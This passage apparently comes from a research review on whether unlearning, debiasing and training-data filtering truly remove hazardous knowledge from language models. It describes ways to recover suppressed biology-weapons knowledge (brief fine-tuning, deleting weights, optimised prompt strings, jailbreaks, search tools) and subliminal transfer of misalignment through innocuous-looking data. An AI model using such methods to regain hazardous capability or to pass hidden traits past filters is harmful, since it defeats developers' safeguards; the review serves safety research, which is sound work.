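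The relearning test was also mild, using about half a million tokens per subject at every model size, roughly 1/600 of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. Larger models would need more tokens to relearn a subject, so some of the improvement with size was to be expected with a fixed amount. GRAM resisted this test about as well as filtering did, while the knowledge returned quickly after an unlearning method similar to the MaxEnt objective described earlier. Since GRAM approximates filtering, someone with the weights and enough data could presumably restore the knowledge with about as much effort as a filtered model would require. If the developer's complete model leaked with its modules attached, an attacker would have the knowledge without any retraining.

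Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the work on GRAM, says that the company has not used the method in any production model and may never do so. Nobody has tested how it interacts with the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The summary adds that some dangerous knowledge may be too closely connected to general knowledge for any method, including GRAM and filtering, to separate them cleanly.

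## What a model can infer from the data a filter leaves

In the recovery experiments above, someone deliberately taught a filtered model the missing subject. Filtered content can also return during ordinary training. A model may infer a deleted fact from hints in many documents, learn it from near-copies and fragments that the filter missed, or pick up a trait from text that another model wrote.

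### Inference across documents

A filter that deletes every statement of a fact may leave indirect evidence for it. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a language model can combine such evidence. They gave five large cities meaningless labels, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance or direction between a labelled city and a known one. No document identified any of the five cities. One distance leaves a circle of possible places, a second narrows it to two points, and a third usually leaves only one. To make the task harder, they used only known cities at least 2,000 km away and added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance.

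When asked which city a label stood for, the fine-tuned models named the right one 56% of the time. They gave an average probability of 57% to the right local food in a five-way choice where the wrong answers came from nearby countries. They answered without writing out any reasoning, so their output did not show the inference. Treutlein and colleagues call this ability *inductive out-of-context reasoning*, where "out-of-context" means that the evidence appears in training but not in the prompt.

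Each document can contain very little evidence. In another task, each document reported a single flip of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Over n flips, the share of heads has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / n) for the first coin and √(0.8 × 0.2 / n) for the second. Identifying the coin correctly 90% of the time requires the 0.1 gap between the coins' probabilities to be about 1.28 times the sum of these standard deviations, which takes roughly 120 flips. When asked, all the models favoured 80%, but those trained on the 80% coin favoured it more strongly. From the strength of this preference, the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 runs with GPT-3.5 and all eight with GPT-4.

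Putting the same evidence in a prompt helped much less than training on it. GPT-3.5 did no better on the cities with up to 200 of the documents in its prompt than with none, when it couldn't write out its reasoning. A developer therefore can't assume that a model won't infer something from its training documents just because it fails to infer it from the same documents in a prompt.

When the hidden city was Ankara, the models answered Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. They could often state a simple function such as x + 14 after seeing only inputs and outputs, but struggled with more complicated ones. When the data came from a mixture of two unnamed functions, they identified the pair poorly, though better than chance.

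In the city task, the models seem to have matched a label to a city that was already well covered in their training data. GPT-3.5 had already been trained on a great deal of text about Paris, whereas a model trained on filtered data would have to infer the deleted fact without having seen it. The evidence was also unusually concentrated, with about 5,000 training examples per city. Treutlein and colleagues concluded in 2024 that current models were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

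That conclusion may not hold for newer models. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. On three of these, it was no better at the training task, so its advantage on those three came from using what it had learned. But the two models may differ in architecture and fine-tuning method as well as size, and both are several generations old. Treutlein and colleagues recommend testing one model family at several sizes, which would give a clearer answer.

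Models can also infer a general disposition from examples of it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier work by Betley and colleagues in which models called themselves risky after training on choices that consistently favoured the risky option. The same group trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds, and according to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), it began to act as if it came from the 19th century in general. A filter that removes only explicit descriptions of a trait would leave such examples in place. Technical text may similarly contain traces of the people who wrote it.

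### Near-copies and fragments

Unwanted text can also survive because the filter defines a match too narrowly. Many filters look for *n-grams*, runs of n consecutive tokens. If n is large, the filter deletes only long exact matches, but reducing n makes it also delete passages that share a short phrase with the unwanted text.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They took the first 50 tokens of every document, gave the model the first 25, and checked whether it produced the other 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 passages. The researchers then deleted these passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch. When they deleted only exact 50-token matches, the new model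 still completed up to 40% of the passages word for word. When they deleted everything that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a passage, it still completed about 1%.

A near-copy escapes an n-gram filter if it shares no run of n consecutive tokens with the original. The last column of the table, calculated from this rule, gives the smallest number of changes that would let a copy of a 50-token passage escape the filter.

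| Shortest match the filter deletes | Training tokens kept | Changed tokens needed to escape |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 99.95% | 1 |
| 20 tokens | 99.38% | 2 |
| 10 tokens | 98.38% | 5 |
| 5 tokens | 69.05% | 10 |

The strictest filter deleted about 10 billion tokens, although the passages came to fewer than 8 million. It removed so much extra text because many five-token runs are ordinary phrases that occur all over the web.

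Most of what survived the exact filter was easy to explain. Many of the passages were boilerplate, such as family-history pages that differ only in the surname. Liu and colleagues searched the original training data for a random sample of the surviving passages and found near-copies of every one. Under the strictest filter, more of the survivors were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen that sequence. Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model had recreated a distinctive passage from general knowledge. The 40% therefore mostly measures how much the filter missed, and is only weak evidence of how well the models can infer.

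The experiment exposes a problem with using a never-trained model as the reference for unlearning. The new model had never seen the deleted passages, by the filter's definition, yet many of them could be recovered from it, so an unlearning method that matched it perfectly would leave them recoverable too. Whether a passage counts as part of the training data depends on n. With a large n, the filter misses copies with trivial changes, while with a small n, it counts a passage as present because of a common phrase.

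Liu and colleagues argue that no choice of n would solve this, because information about a text can reach a model in other forms. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned existing models on heavily altered versions of a text that shared no long run of tokens with the original. The models could often reproduce the original exactly, and larger models generally did better. The effect required a dataset built for the purpose, and they did not achieve it with naturally occurring text.

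A filter meant to remove knowledge rather than exact wording can fail if it leaves even fragments. An early example is GPT-2, which picked up French from quotations in English documents. A more recent one comes from "vintage" language models, which learn only from historical text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The team used an n-gram classifier to remove documents with signs of a later date. An earlier version with 7 billion weights still knew that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and could name New Deal laws, and the larger model knows some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

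Levine and colleagues blame imperfect filtering. Modern documents can carry the wrong date, and old books can contain modern introductions or footnotes. Newer AI systems that transcribe scanned pages also sometimes insert modern facts into old texts.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took further precautions with a model trained on text up to 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details. For the training that taught the model to answer questions, they accepted only answers built from words in a historical source, apart from a short list of function words. To test the result, they measured the model's surprise at descriptions of historical events,

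−log₂ p(description) / length in bytes,

where p is the probability that the model gives to the text. Surprise rose for events after the cutoff, while a modern model's surprise stayed fairly flat. This suggests that the model lacks most later knowledge, but an average over many events could hide isolated leaks.

### Traits in text written by another model

Modern influence also reached talkie during its chatbot training, because a modern AI model judged its answers. Afterwards, the version with 7 billion weights wrote in listicles, the numbered lists popular on modern websites. A filter could recognise a listicle, but in subliminal learning, the concern raised earlier about distillation, the data contains no visible sign of the trait.

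In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the fine-tuned copy chose owls about 60% of the time, up from about 12%. *Nature* published the study in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

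The same thing happened with other animals and with broad misalignment, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Code and written-out mathematical reasoning could also carry the traits. Cloud and colleagues read many examples and found no signs of the traits, and language models could not reliably detect them when asked.

Transfer worked mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano affected another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not a student based on Qwen2.5. A simplified version of a theorem in the study shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose that teacher and student begin with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. For a given input, let J be the table of slopes that gives the effect of each weight on each output. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's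 by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the two movements is

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which cannot be negative. Whatever the input, even one that has nothing to do with owls, this step never takes the student further from the teacher's change. Networks with different starting weights have different slopes, so the argument no longer applies.

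The theorem doesn't show how far a trait will transfer over many steps. It also doesn't rule out transfer between different models, and the pretraining work mentioned earlier reports some.

### Artefact or mechanism

Much of the 2026 debate concerns low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices,

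W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where α sets the size of the change and the rank r limits its complexity. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. The best rank depended on the animal: 8 for cats and 64 for owls.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. In one experiment, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the system prompt used in training. With no system prompt, it did so in 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of particular training settings.

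Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training, but they offer a mechanism. A steering vector is a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its representations. They calculated the teacher's vector as

v = average over x of [h(owl prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)],

where h is the model's representation of an input x under each system prompt. During fine-tuning, the student learned a closely aligned vector. When the researchers removed v from the teacher while it generated the numbers, almost nothing transferred. When they reversed the student's shift along its own vector, more than half of the trait disappeared.

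This account explains why some preferences don't transfer. For four animals, including rabbits and frogs, adding the vector directly to the original model had no effect, and students did not learn to prefer them either. The account also suggests why transfer usually fails between models, because different models represent the same concept in different directions.

The two explanations are largely compatible. Nief and colleagues describe the conditions under which the effect appears, and Blank and colleagues describe what happens inside the model when it does. If both are right, developers who use low-rank fine-tuning have more reason to worry than those who train all the weights.

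The effect is fragile, but it can still be harmful. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed an owl preference through ten generations of students, each a fresh copy of the same base model trained on numbers its predecessor generated. The share of answers mentioning owls fell from 100% in the teachers to 55.6% in the first students and 21.1% in the tenth generation. These figures come from three chains, two of which the researchers chose because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers.

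With an empty system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but their representations were still shifted in the teachers' direction. When Vo and colleagues added the difference between a final student and the base model to the untouched base model, it mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers under the same empty prompt. The missing system prompt had suppressed the preference without removing it, so a safety test that uses a different prompt from the one used in training could miss such a trait.

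### Can a better filter catch it?

Removing text that mentions or favours the trait does not stop the transfer. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a dolphin-loving model paraphrase sentences about other subjects, with strict checks that the meaning stayed the same. Student models trained on these paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than those trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the difference was still 18.1 points. The effect was strong for dolphins and eagles, weak for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

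Data attribution works differently, by estimating how much each piece of training data contributes to a chosen behaviour, whatever its apparent meaning. One common estimate is

∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(q),

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on a piece of training data z, ∇L(q) is the gradient on an answer q that shows the behaviour, and H describes how the loss curves as the weights change. The score is high if training on z would also make the answer q more likely. Calculating H exactly is impractical for a large model, so researchers use approximations.

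Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested this on three models and three animals per model. In one Qwen model, the 10% of tokens with the highest attribution scores transferred a preference for dogs about as well as the whole dataset did, so attribution had found the tokens that carried the preference. Attribution worked much less well for elephants in the same model. Scoring whole number sequences was less effective than scoring tokens, and in one of the other models it barely worked for any animal except dogs.

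A method based on *divergence tokens*, the points where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers, was usually better. But it requires those other teachers for comparison, and attribution requires examples of the behaviour. Both requirements are hard to meet for a developer who doesn't know which trait to look for. Cloud and colleagues warn that filtering may not be enough to prevent such transfer, even in principle.

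### From single facts to whole subjects

The hazardous knowledge that developers try to filter out is a body of technical knowledge, much larger than the identity of a city or a fondness for owls. Vintage models provide a rough test of whether inference can fill a gap of that size. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example Python programs and asked them to write new ones. The models improved slowly with size, but every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. The most impressive was a decoder for a simple cipher, which a model wrote by changing a plus sign in the encoding program to a minus sign.

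The test probably understates what a good model could infer, because errors in machine transcription make historical text much less useful for training. In controlled experiments, models trained on uncorrected machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as those trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Still, the result agrees with *Deep Ignorance*, where the filtered models had learned plenty of general biology but scored no better than chance on one version of the test of hazardous knowledge. So far, models have inferred single facts, simple rules and general dispositions from information spread across documents, but not a whole technical subject.

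Models have learned much more from fragments and documents that the filter missed, including some of a foreign language and the outline of two decades of history. This is therefore the best-established way for a model to acquire broad knowledge despite filtering, and also the easiest to reduce with a better filter. It is less clear how much technical detail a model could assemble this way, because talkie's leaked knowledge consists of famous events that many documents mention. A laboratory procedure described in only a few places would leave far fewer fragments.

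Subliminal learning has mostly transferred preferences and broad tendencies. The closest it has come to transferring technical knowledge is the arbitrary numerical task described earlier, which Dubiński and colleagues' student model learned only partly. Testing whether it transfers hazardous knowledge would mean training a filtered model on harmless text written by an unfiltered one, then comparing how quickly it and an ordinary filtered model learn the subject that was filtered out.

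## Whether the three failures have one cause

It is tempting to explain the failures of debiasing, unlearning and filtering with one argument:

1. The information or skill no longer showed in one test.
2. It showed in a stronger test.
3. Recovering it took less effort than learning it from nothing.
4. So the method had suppressed it without removing it.

The conclusion follows from the definition of suppression, so the argument works for any method that satisfies the three premises.

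### Checking the premises

Of the three methods, unlearning best fits the explanation of suppression without removal. Unlearned models do badly on the forgotten subject until a little fine-tuning restores their performance, and Lee and colleagues' bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than a model that had never seen any Korean learned it.

Debiasing satisfies the first two premises, since the adversary scored at chance and a newly trained classifier did better. It satisfies the third only trivially. If a representation were independent of race, no amount of training would let a classifier predict race from it on new tweets, so any success takes less training than it would if race had been removed. Recovery was not easy in the ordinary sense. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, the new classifier trained on as many labelled tweets as the network that learned race directly from the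 text, and was far less accurate. Anyone who has the tweets would therefore do better to use them, but the leak matters when someone has only the representation, or when a decision depends on it.

Of the three failures, filtering's is the hardest to explain as suppression without removal. If the filter misses some documents, the model learns from them in the normal way and ordinary prompts bring the material out, as with the French that GPT-2 picked up from quotations. Nothing in the model suppresses this knowledge. If the filter catches everything, and the model can't infer the subject from what is left, a stronger test finds nothing. Fine-tuning then teaches the subject for the first time, so it takes no less training than it would for a model never trained on the subject.

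| Method | What it alters | Test it passed | What recovered the material | Baseline | Suppressed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiasing | Representation | The adversary scored at chance | A newly trained classifier | Guessing | Yes |
| Unlearning | Weights | Questions on the forgotten subject | Brief fine-tuning, even on other facts | A model never taught the subject | Usually |
| Filtering that misses some text | Training data | The filter's own rule for a match | Ordinary prompts | A model trained with a stricter filter | No, the model learned it openly |
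| Complete filtering | Training data | Questions on the missing subject | Fine-tuning on that subject | The filtered model itself | No, fine-tuning taught it |

The last row raises a doubt about the first two. Probing and fine-tuning both involve training, which can supply information that was not already there. If that explains the recoveries, the tests understate how well debiasing and unlearning have worked.

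### Control tasks for probes

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using representations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, because they made them up after it was trained, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

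A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points, and it could have done well on almost any labelling. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer to 10 units, accuracy on the real labels stayed at 97.2% and selectivity rose to 16.6 points. The larger probe also scored 97.1% on a version of ELMo whose context-reading layers had random weights, so a high score is weak evidence of what those layers have learned.

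Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes them as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to rule out a particular shortcut. Its probes predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning will help a model reach the right answer when inserted into another run. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position in the chain. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control.

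In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject the worry behind control tasks, which is that a probe may learn a task instead of reading the information from the representation. They argue that there is no difference between the two, because a probe that learns a task from a representation is using information in that representation. They recommend always using the most accurate probe. They also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is a large part of knowing a language.

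The two groups are asking different questions. Hewitt and Liang want to know whether a network has learned to organise words by part of speech. In debiasing, the question is whether anyone can predict the attribute. For that purpose Pimentel and colleagues are right, because a representation still leaks a person's race even if only a large probe can extract it.

Memorising the training tweets would help an attacker with new ones only if something recurs in both, as words do in the control task. In Elazar and Goldberg's gender and age data, the same people may recur, because all the tweets came from 436 people. If one person's tweets fell into both the training and test sets, the attacker could have learned to recognise individuals rather than gender. A suitable control task would assign each person a random gender. High accuracy on that task would mean the leak mostly affects people whose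 gender the attacker already knows.

### Independent facts for unlearning

Fine-tuning is harder to defend as a test, because it changes the model being tested. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), Feng, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about the invented authors in TOFU. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly, even though Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU and so had not been trained on facts about these authors. Feng and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations in the dataset, meaning patterns that help a model pick the right answer without having learned the fact. An unlearned model could improve in the same way, and a tester might mistake the gain for recovered knowledge.

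A prompt can carry information into a model too. In one attack, researchers used an automated search to find a 100-token string that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can hold 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits. Specifying one of four answers takes 2 bits, so specifying the right answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions takes 1,430 bits. Feng and colleagues conclude that the string may have contained the answers.

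That calculation only shows that the string could have held the answers. The search used fewer than ten questions, so the answers to the rest could only have come from a model. This is possible because the search also pushed the unlearned model's representations towards those of the original, which still had the knowledge. A better reason for caution is that the effect depended on the answer format. In Feng and colleagues' own test, accuracy with such a string was 53.9% when the model chose a letter but only 26.3% when it wrote out its answer. They recommend that every study report an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the test may feed into the model.

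Deeb and Roger fine-tune on one set of facts (T) and test on unrelated facts (V). This addresses much of this objection, since even long fine-tuning on T should not teach the answers to V.

The safeguard works only if training on T leaves accuracy on V near chance in a model that never learned either group of facts. Deeb and Roger confirmed that this condition holds for their invented birthdays. For facts from pretraining, it is hard to find a comparable model that never learned them, so the independence of T and V depends on how carefully the researchers chose the questions. Some of the recovery on those facts could therefore be the effect that Feng and colleagues describe.

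Other experiments leave much less room for teaching:

- Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, almost completely restored the performance of unlearned models by training them on unrelated data.
- In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), forgotten facts came back after training on text about different people or things in the same format. Text about the same ones in a different format did not bring them back.
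- Feng and colleagues cite a test by Łucki and colleagues in which fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Five examples cannot contain the answers to some 400 additional questions.
- Shankar and colleagues report another of Łucki and colleagues' findings, that between 0.9% and 2.4% of a model's weights carried the whole effect of unlearning. Deleting those weights raised accuracy on hazardous knowledge by at least 10 points for every method tested.

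The last result is the most convincing, since deleting weights can hardly teach a model biology. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) adds evidence from ordinary fine-tuning. It looked at facts that a model began to get right during fine-tuning although they were not in the fine-tuning data. These facts were few, and the model already showed some hidden knowledge of most of them. Where it showed none, accuracy barely changed. The objection is a good reason to distrust particular recovery figures, especially on multiple-choice tests, but it can't explain the failures of unlearning as a whole.

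### Reversible changes and usable information

Information theory gives a more general account of how something can be present in a representation and yet invisible to a test. Let C be a protected attribute and R a representation. Their mutual information is

I(R; C) = H(C) − H(C | R),

the uncertainty about C minus the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Processing R can never increase this quantity. If a change f is reversible, it can't reduce it either, because

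I(R; C) ≥ I(f(R); C) ≥ I(f⁻¹(f(R)); C) = I(R; C).

The first step processes R, the second undoes the processing, and the result is the original R, so all the terms must be equal.

Pimentel and colleagues apply this to BERT. If no two sentences produce exactly the same representations, each sentence can in principle be recovered from its representations, so the representations contain as much information about grammar as the sentences do.

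The same reasoning applies to a debiased encoder. A network trained directly on Elazar and Goldberg's tweets predicted race with 83.9% accuracy. For two equally common groups, an accuracy of p implies at least

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information, which here is about 0.36 bits per tweet. If the adversarially trained encoder gives every tweet a different representation, all of that is still there. The attacker's 56.0% corresponds to about 0.01 bits. By this standard, adversarial training had removed nothing and had only made the information much harder to extract.

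To reduce mutual information, a method has to merge inputs that differ in the attribute. In the ideal case that Simai and colleagues describe, two inputs that differ only in gender get the same code, so nobody can tell which input the code came from.

Mutual information is a very strict standard, because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with encrypted messages. An intercepted message contains full information about the enemy's plans, but someone who can't break the code learns nothing from it. They therefore define information relative to a set V of prediction rules that the reader is able to use:

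H_V(C | R) = the lowest average of −log f[R](C) over all rules f in V

I_V(R → C) = H_V(C | no input) − H_V(C | R)

Here f[R](C) is the probability that rule f assigns to the true value of C given R. If V contains every possible rule, this *usable information* equals mutual information. With a smaller V it can be far lower, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes for information stored in a highly nonlinear form. In the earlier example where the attribute is the product of two coordinates, the usable information is 0 bits for linear readers and 1 bit for a reader that can multiply.

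Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing. Decrypting a message makes it more useful, though it adds nothing for a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) argues that limited training data has a similar effect. BERT's representations contain no more information than the original sentence, but a probe can learn from them with fewer examples. Processing can also reduce usable information. When Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much information BERT's representations contain about parts of speech in 11 languages, the estimate was higher than for simple word vectors in only five. In theory BERT's representations can't contain less, since the word itself can be recovered from them, but the probes didn't have enough data to find everything.

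Xu and colleagues point out that adversarial debiasing tries to minimise the information usable by the adversary's own class of networks, which does not guarantee that other classes will extract less. On three datasets, they trained representations of personal records against one type of network, then attacked them with the same type and others. The attackers usually extracted the least information when they belonged to the type used in training.

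Elazar and Goldberg's result is worse than this would predict, because their attacker had the same architecture as the adversary. Usable information depends on the best rule in V, whereas the adversary's score during training reflects only the rule it is using at that point.

### Relearning is a different problem

These definitions suit debiasing well, since debiasing concerns what a reader with certain abilities can extract from a fixed representation. They don't explain how quickly a network relearns a skill, which depends on the path training takes through the space of possible weights. Luo and colleagues' English-only model had learned nothing from French text, yet it learned French faster than a randomly initialized network did.

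Fine-tuning can also fail to recover information that is still in the model, because some methods aim to make fine-tuning slower or harder rather than to remove anything. Deeb and Roger tested one that adds noise to the representations of harmful text. After they tried many learning rates and training lengths, accuracy on V returned to the level of the original model given the same fine-tuning. If they had stopped after one failed attempt, they could have concluded that the information had been removed.

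A probe's failure also doesn't show that the knowledge is gone from the weights. Deeb and Roger note that probes on models treated with RMU don't reach high accuracy, even though suitable prompts can still extract the knowledge.

One could stretch the theory to define a recovery budget formally, by treating the weights as the input and "fine-tune for at most 500 steps, then answer" as the reader. But researchers would still have to run the fine-tuning to find out how much such a reader recovers.

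### Three causes

Even where two methods fail the same test, the reasons may differ. At least three causes are at work.

One cause is optimisation against a particular test. The adversary's score and the loss on the forget set both reward any change that makes the result look right, even if it leaves the information in place. This affects debiasing and unlearning but not ordinary filtering, where nothing in training rewards a poor score on the missing subject.

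A further problem with unlearning is that it starts from weights that already hold the skill. Lee and colleagues' control experiment separates this from the first cause. Both copies of the model never trained on Korean had the same objective, but only the one that started from the bilingual model's weights relearned Korean quickly. The finding that a few percent of the weights account for the whole effect of unlearning also supports this explanation. The starting weights can't explain the debiasing results, because Elazar and Goldberg trained their adversary while the encoder was still learning its task.

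The third cause is redundancy in the data, which gives an encoder many ways to pick up dialect. Elazar and Goldberg combined parts of an ordinary encoder with parts of one trained against five adversaries. Replacing either part of the adversarially trained encoder with its ordinary counterpart made dialect easier to recover. The ordinary word embeddings raised the attacker's accuracy from 54.8% to 59.3%, and the ordinary sentence-reading part raised it from 54.8% to 67.8%.

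Redundancy is also the main reason filters fail, because near-copies, quotations and indirect evidence of the filtered material remain in the training data. It limits unlearning too. Feng and colleagues point out that successful unlearning may be impossible if the retain set and the forget set are not independent, because keeping what the model learned from the retain set preserves part of the forget set.

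Each cause needs its own remedy. Testing with new and varied readers shows when a method has been optimised against a single test. Distilling into a new network discards the old weights, but the new network will learn a deleted passage again if its training data contains near-copies. Better labels catch more of this redundant text.

### One pattern or two

There is still a good case for treating the failures as one pattern. In each case, developers could have assumed that something was gone because a limited test didn't find it. An adversary that performs at chance, a low score on forget questions and a search that finds no exact matches are all weak evidence of removal, for much the same reason. Any claim of removal therefore needs a stated extraction method, budget and baseline, which developers can provide without knowing which of the three causes is responsible.

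Explaining all three failures as suppression without removal is misleading, because complete filtering is an exception. Better probes and longer tests may find more knowledge of a subject in an unlearned model, but they can't find any in a model that never encountered the subject and can't infer it. The remaining problem with the filtered model is that someone can easily add that knowledge.

The value of the exception depends on how much access someone has to the model. Someone who can only send prompts may find one that elicits suppressed knowledge, whereas a filtered model can work only with what the prompt supplies. For someone who has the weights and suitable training material, filtering adds only the work of fine-tuning.

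## Keeping hazardous knowledge out of AI systems

The harm from incomplete removal depends on the model's abilities and on who has access to it. A model that can search the web or reason at length may fill a gap in its knowledge without retraining.

### Closed models without search tools

A closed model runs on the developer's own computers, and its users see only its answers. They can't fine-tune it to restore suppressed knowledge, even if a little fine-tuning would be enough. Their main option is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse. O'Brien argues in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to help with a subject it knows nothing about. Refusal training and unlearning give weaker protection than never teaching the model the subject, because they may leave the knowledge in the weights, where a prompt could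 still reach it.

A filter for hazardous knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. It only has to leave the model with too little of that knowledge to be useful, however fast the model would relearn the rest. But a filter can fail to do even that. When Chen and colleagues filtered text about weapons of mass destruction from a medium-sized model's training data, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses on the others, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. By that formula, k was about 12% without the filter and about 8% with it.

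Their experiment also shows how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. Their most accurate classifier on labelled test documents was a large language model following written instructions. When they used it as a second check after a smaller classifier, the trained model's score on the harmful questions went up slightly. Chen and colleagues suspect that the test documents, which a language model had written, differed too much from real training data. A developer may therefore have to train a model to find out whether a filter works.

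The fine-tuning tests described earlier are also useful for closed models, because the developer can run them before release. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier papers which argue that a model that withstands many kinds of tampering probably lacks the knowledge. If so, a jailbreak should extract little from it. Filtering would also give some protection if someone stole the weights, whereas a classifier that screens users' messages would not, because the thief could run the model without it.

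### Models that can look things up

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that removing knowledge can't stop a capable model from using it, because anyone can put it back through the prompt. In their example, a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. A developer who wants to prevent discussion of tigers deletes that concept perfectly. The model still has the concepts "big", "striped" and "cat", which it needs for other animals, so a user can restore the concept of a tiger with a one-sentence definition. Deleting "striped" as well would damage the model's concept of a zebra.

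In symbols, let M be the original model, M̂ the model after removal, and X̂ the removed material. The worry is that

M̂(prompt + X̂) ≈ M(X̂),

so that with the right prompt the treated model answers as the original would. The argument applies equally to a model that never saw the material, which means that even the never-trained reference falls short if the aim is to prevent a certain use. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to screen what goes into a model and what comes out. They expect such screening to be imperfect, partly because whether a request is harmful depends on its context.

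The tiger example is limited because the user has to know what a tiger is. A user can easily supply one sentence, but a technical subject may fill hundreds of papers, and a person who could pick out and explain the right ones may not need the model. But a model with a search tool can fetch the material itself.

O'Brien and colleagues tested part of this with their filtered models, using multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote about 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the WMDP collection. Each question was meant to be one that an expert could answer without help and that a layperson would find hard alone but trivial with the abstract. In the closed-book version, the model being tested saw only the question, and in the open-book version it also saw the abstract. The filtered models did well on the open-book version, but models treated with circuit breaking, which scrambles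 a model's representations of unwanted text, often failed even when the abstract gave them the answer. No model withstood fine-tuning combined with the open-book format, so filtering and circuit breaking together are a more convincing defence for a closed model than for one with published weights.

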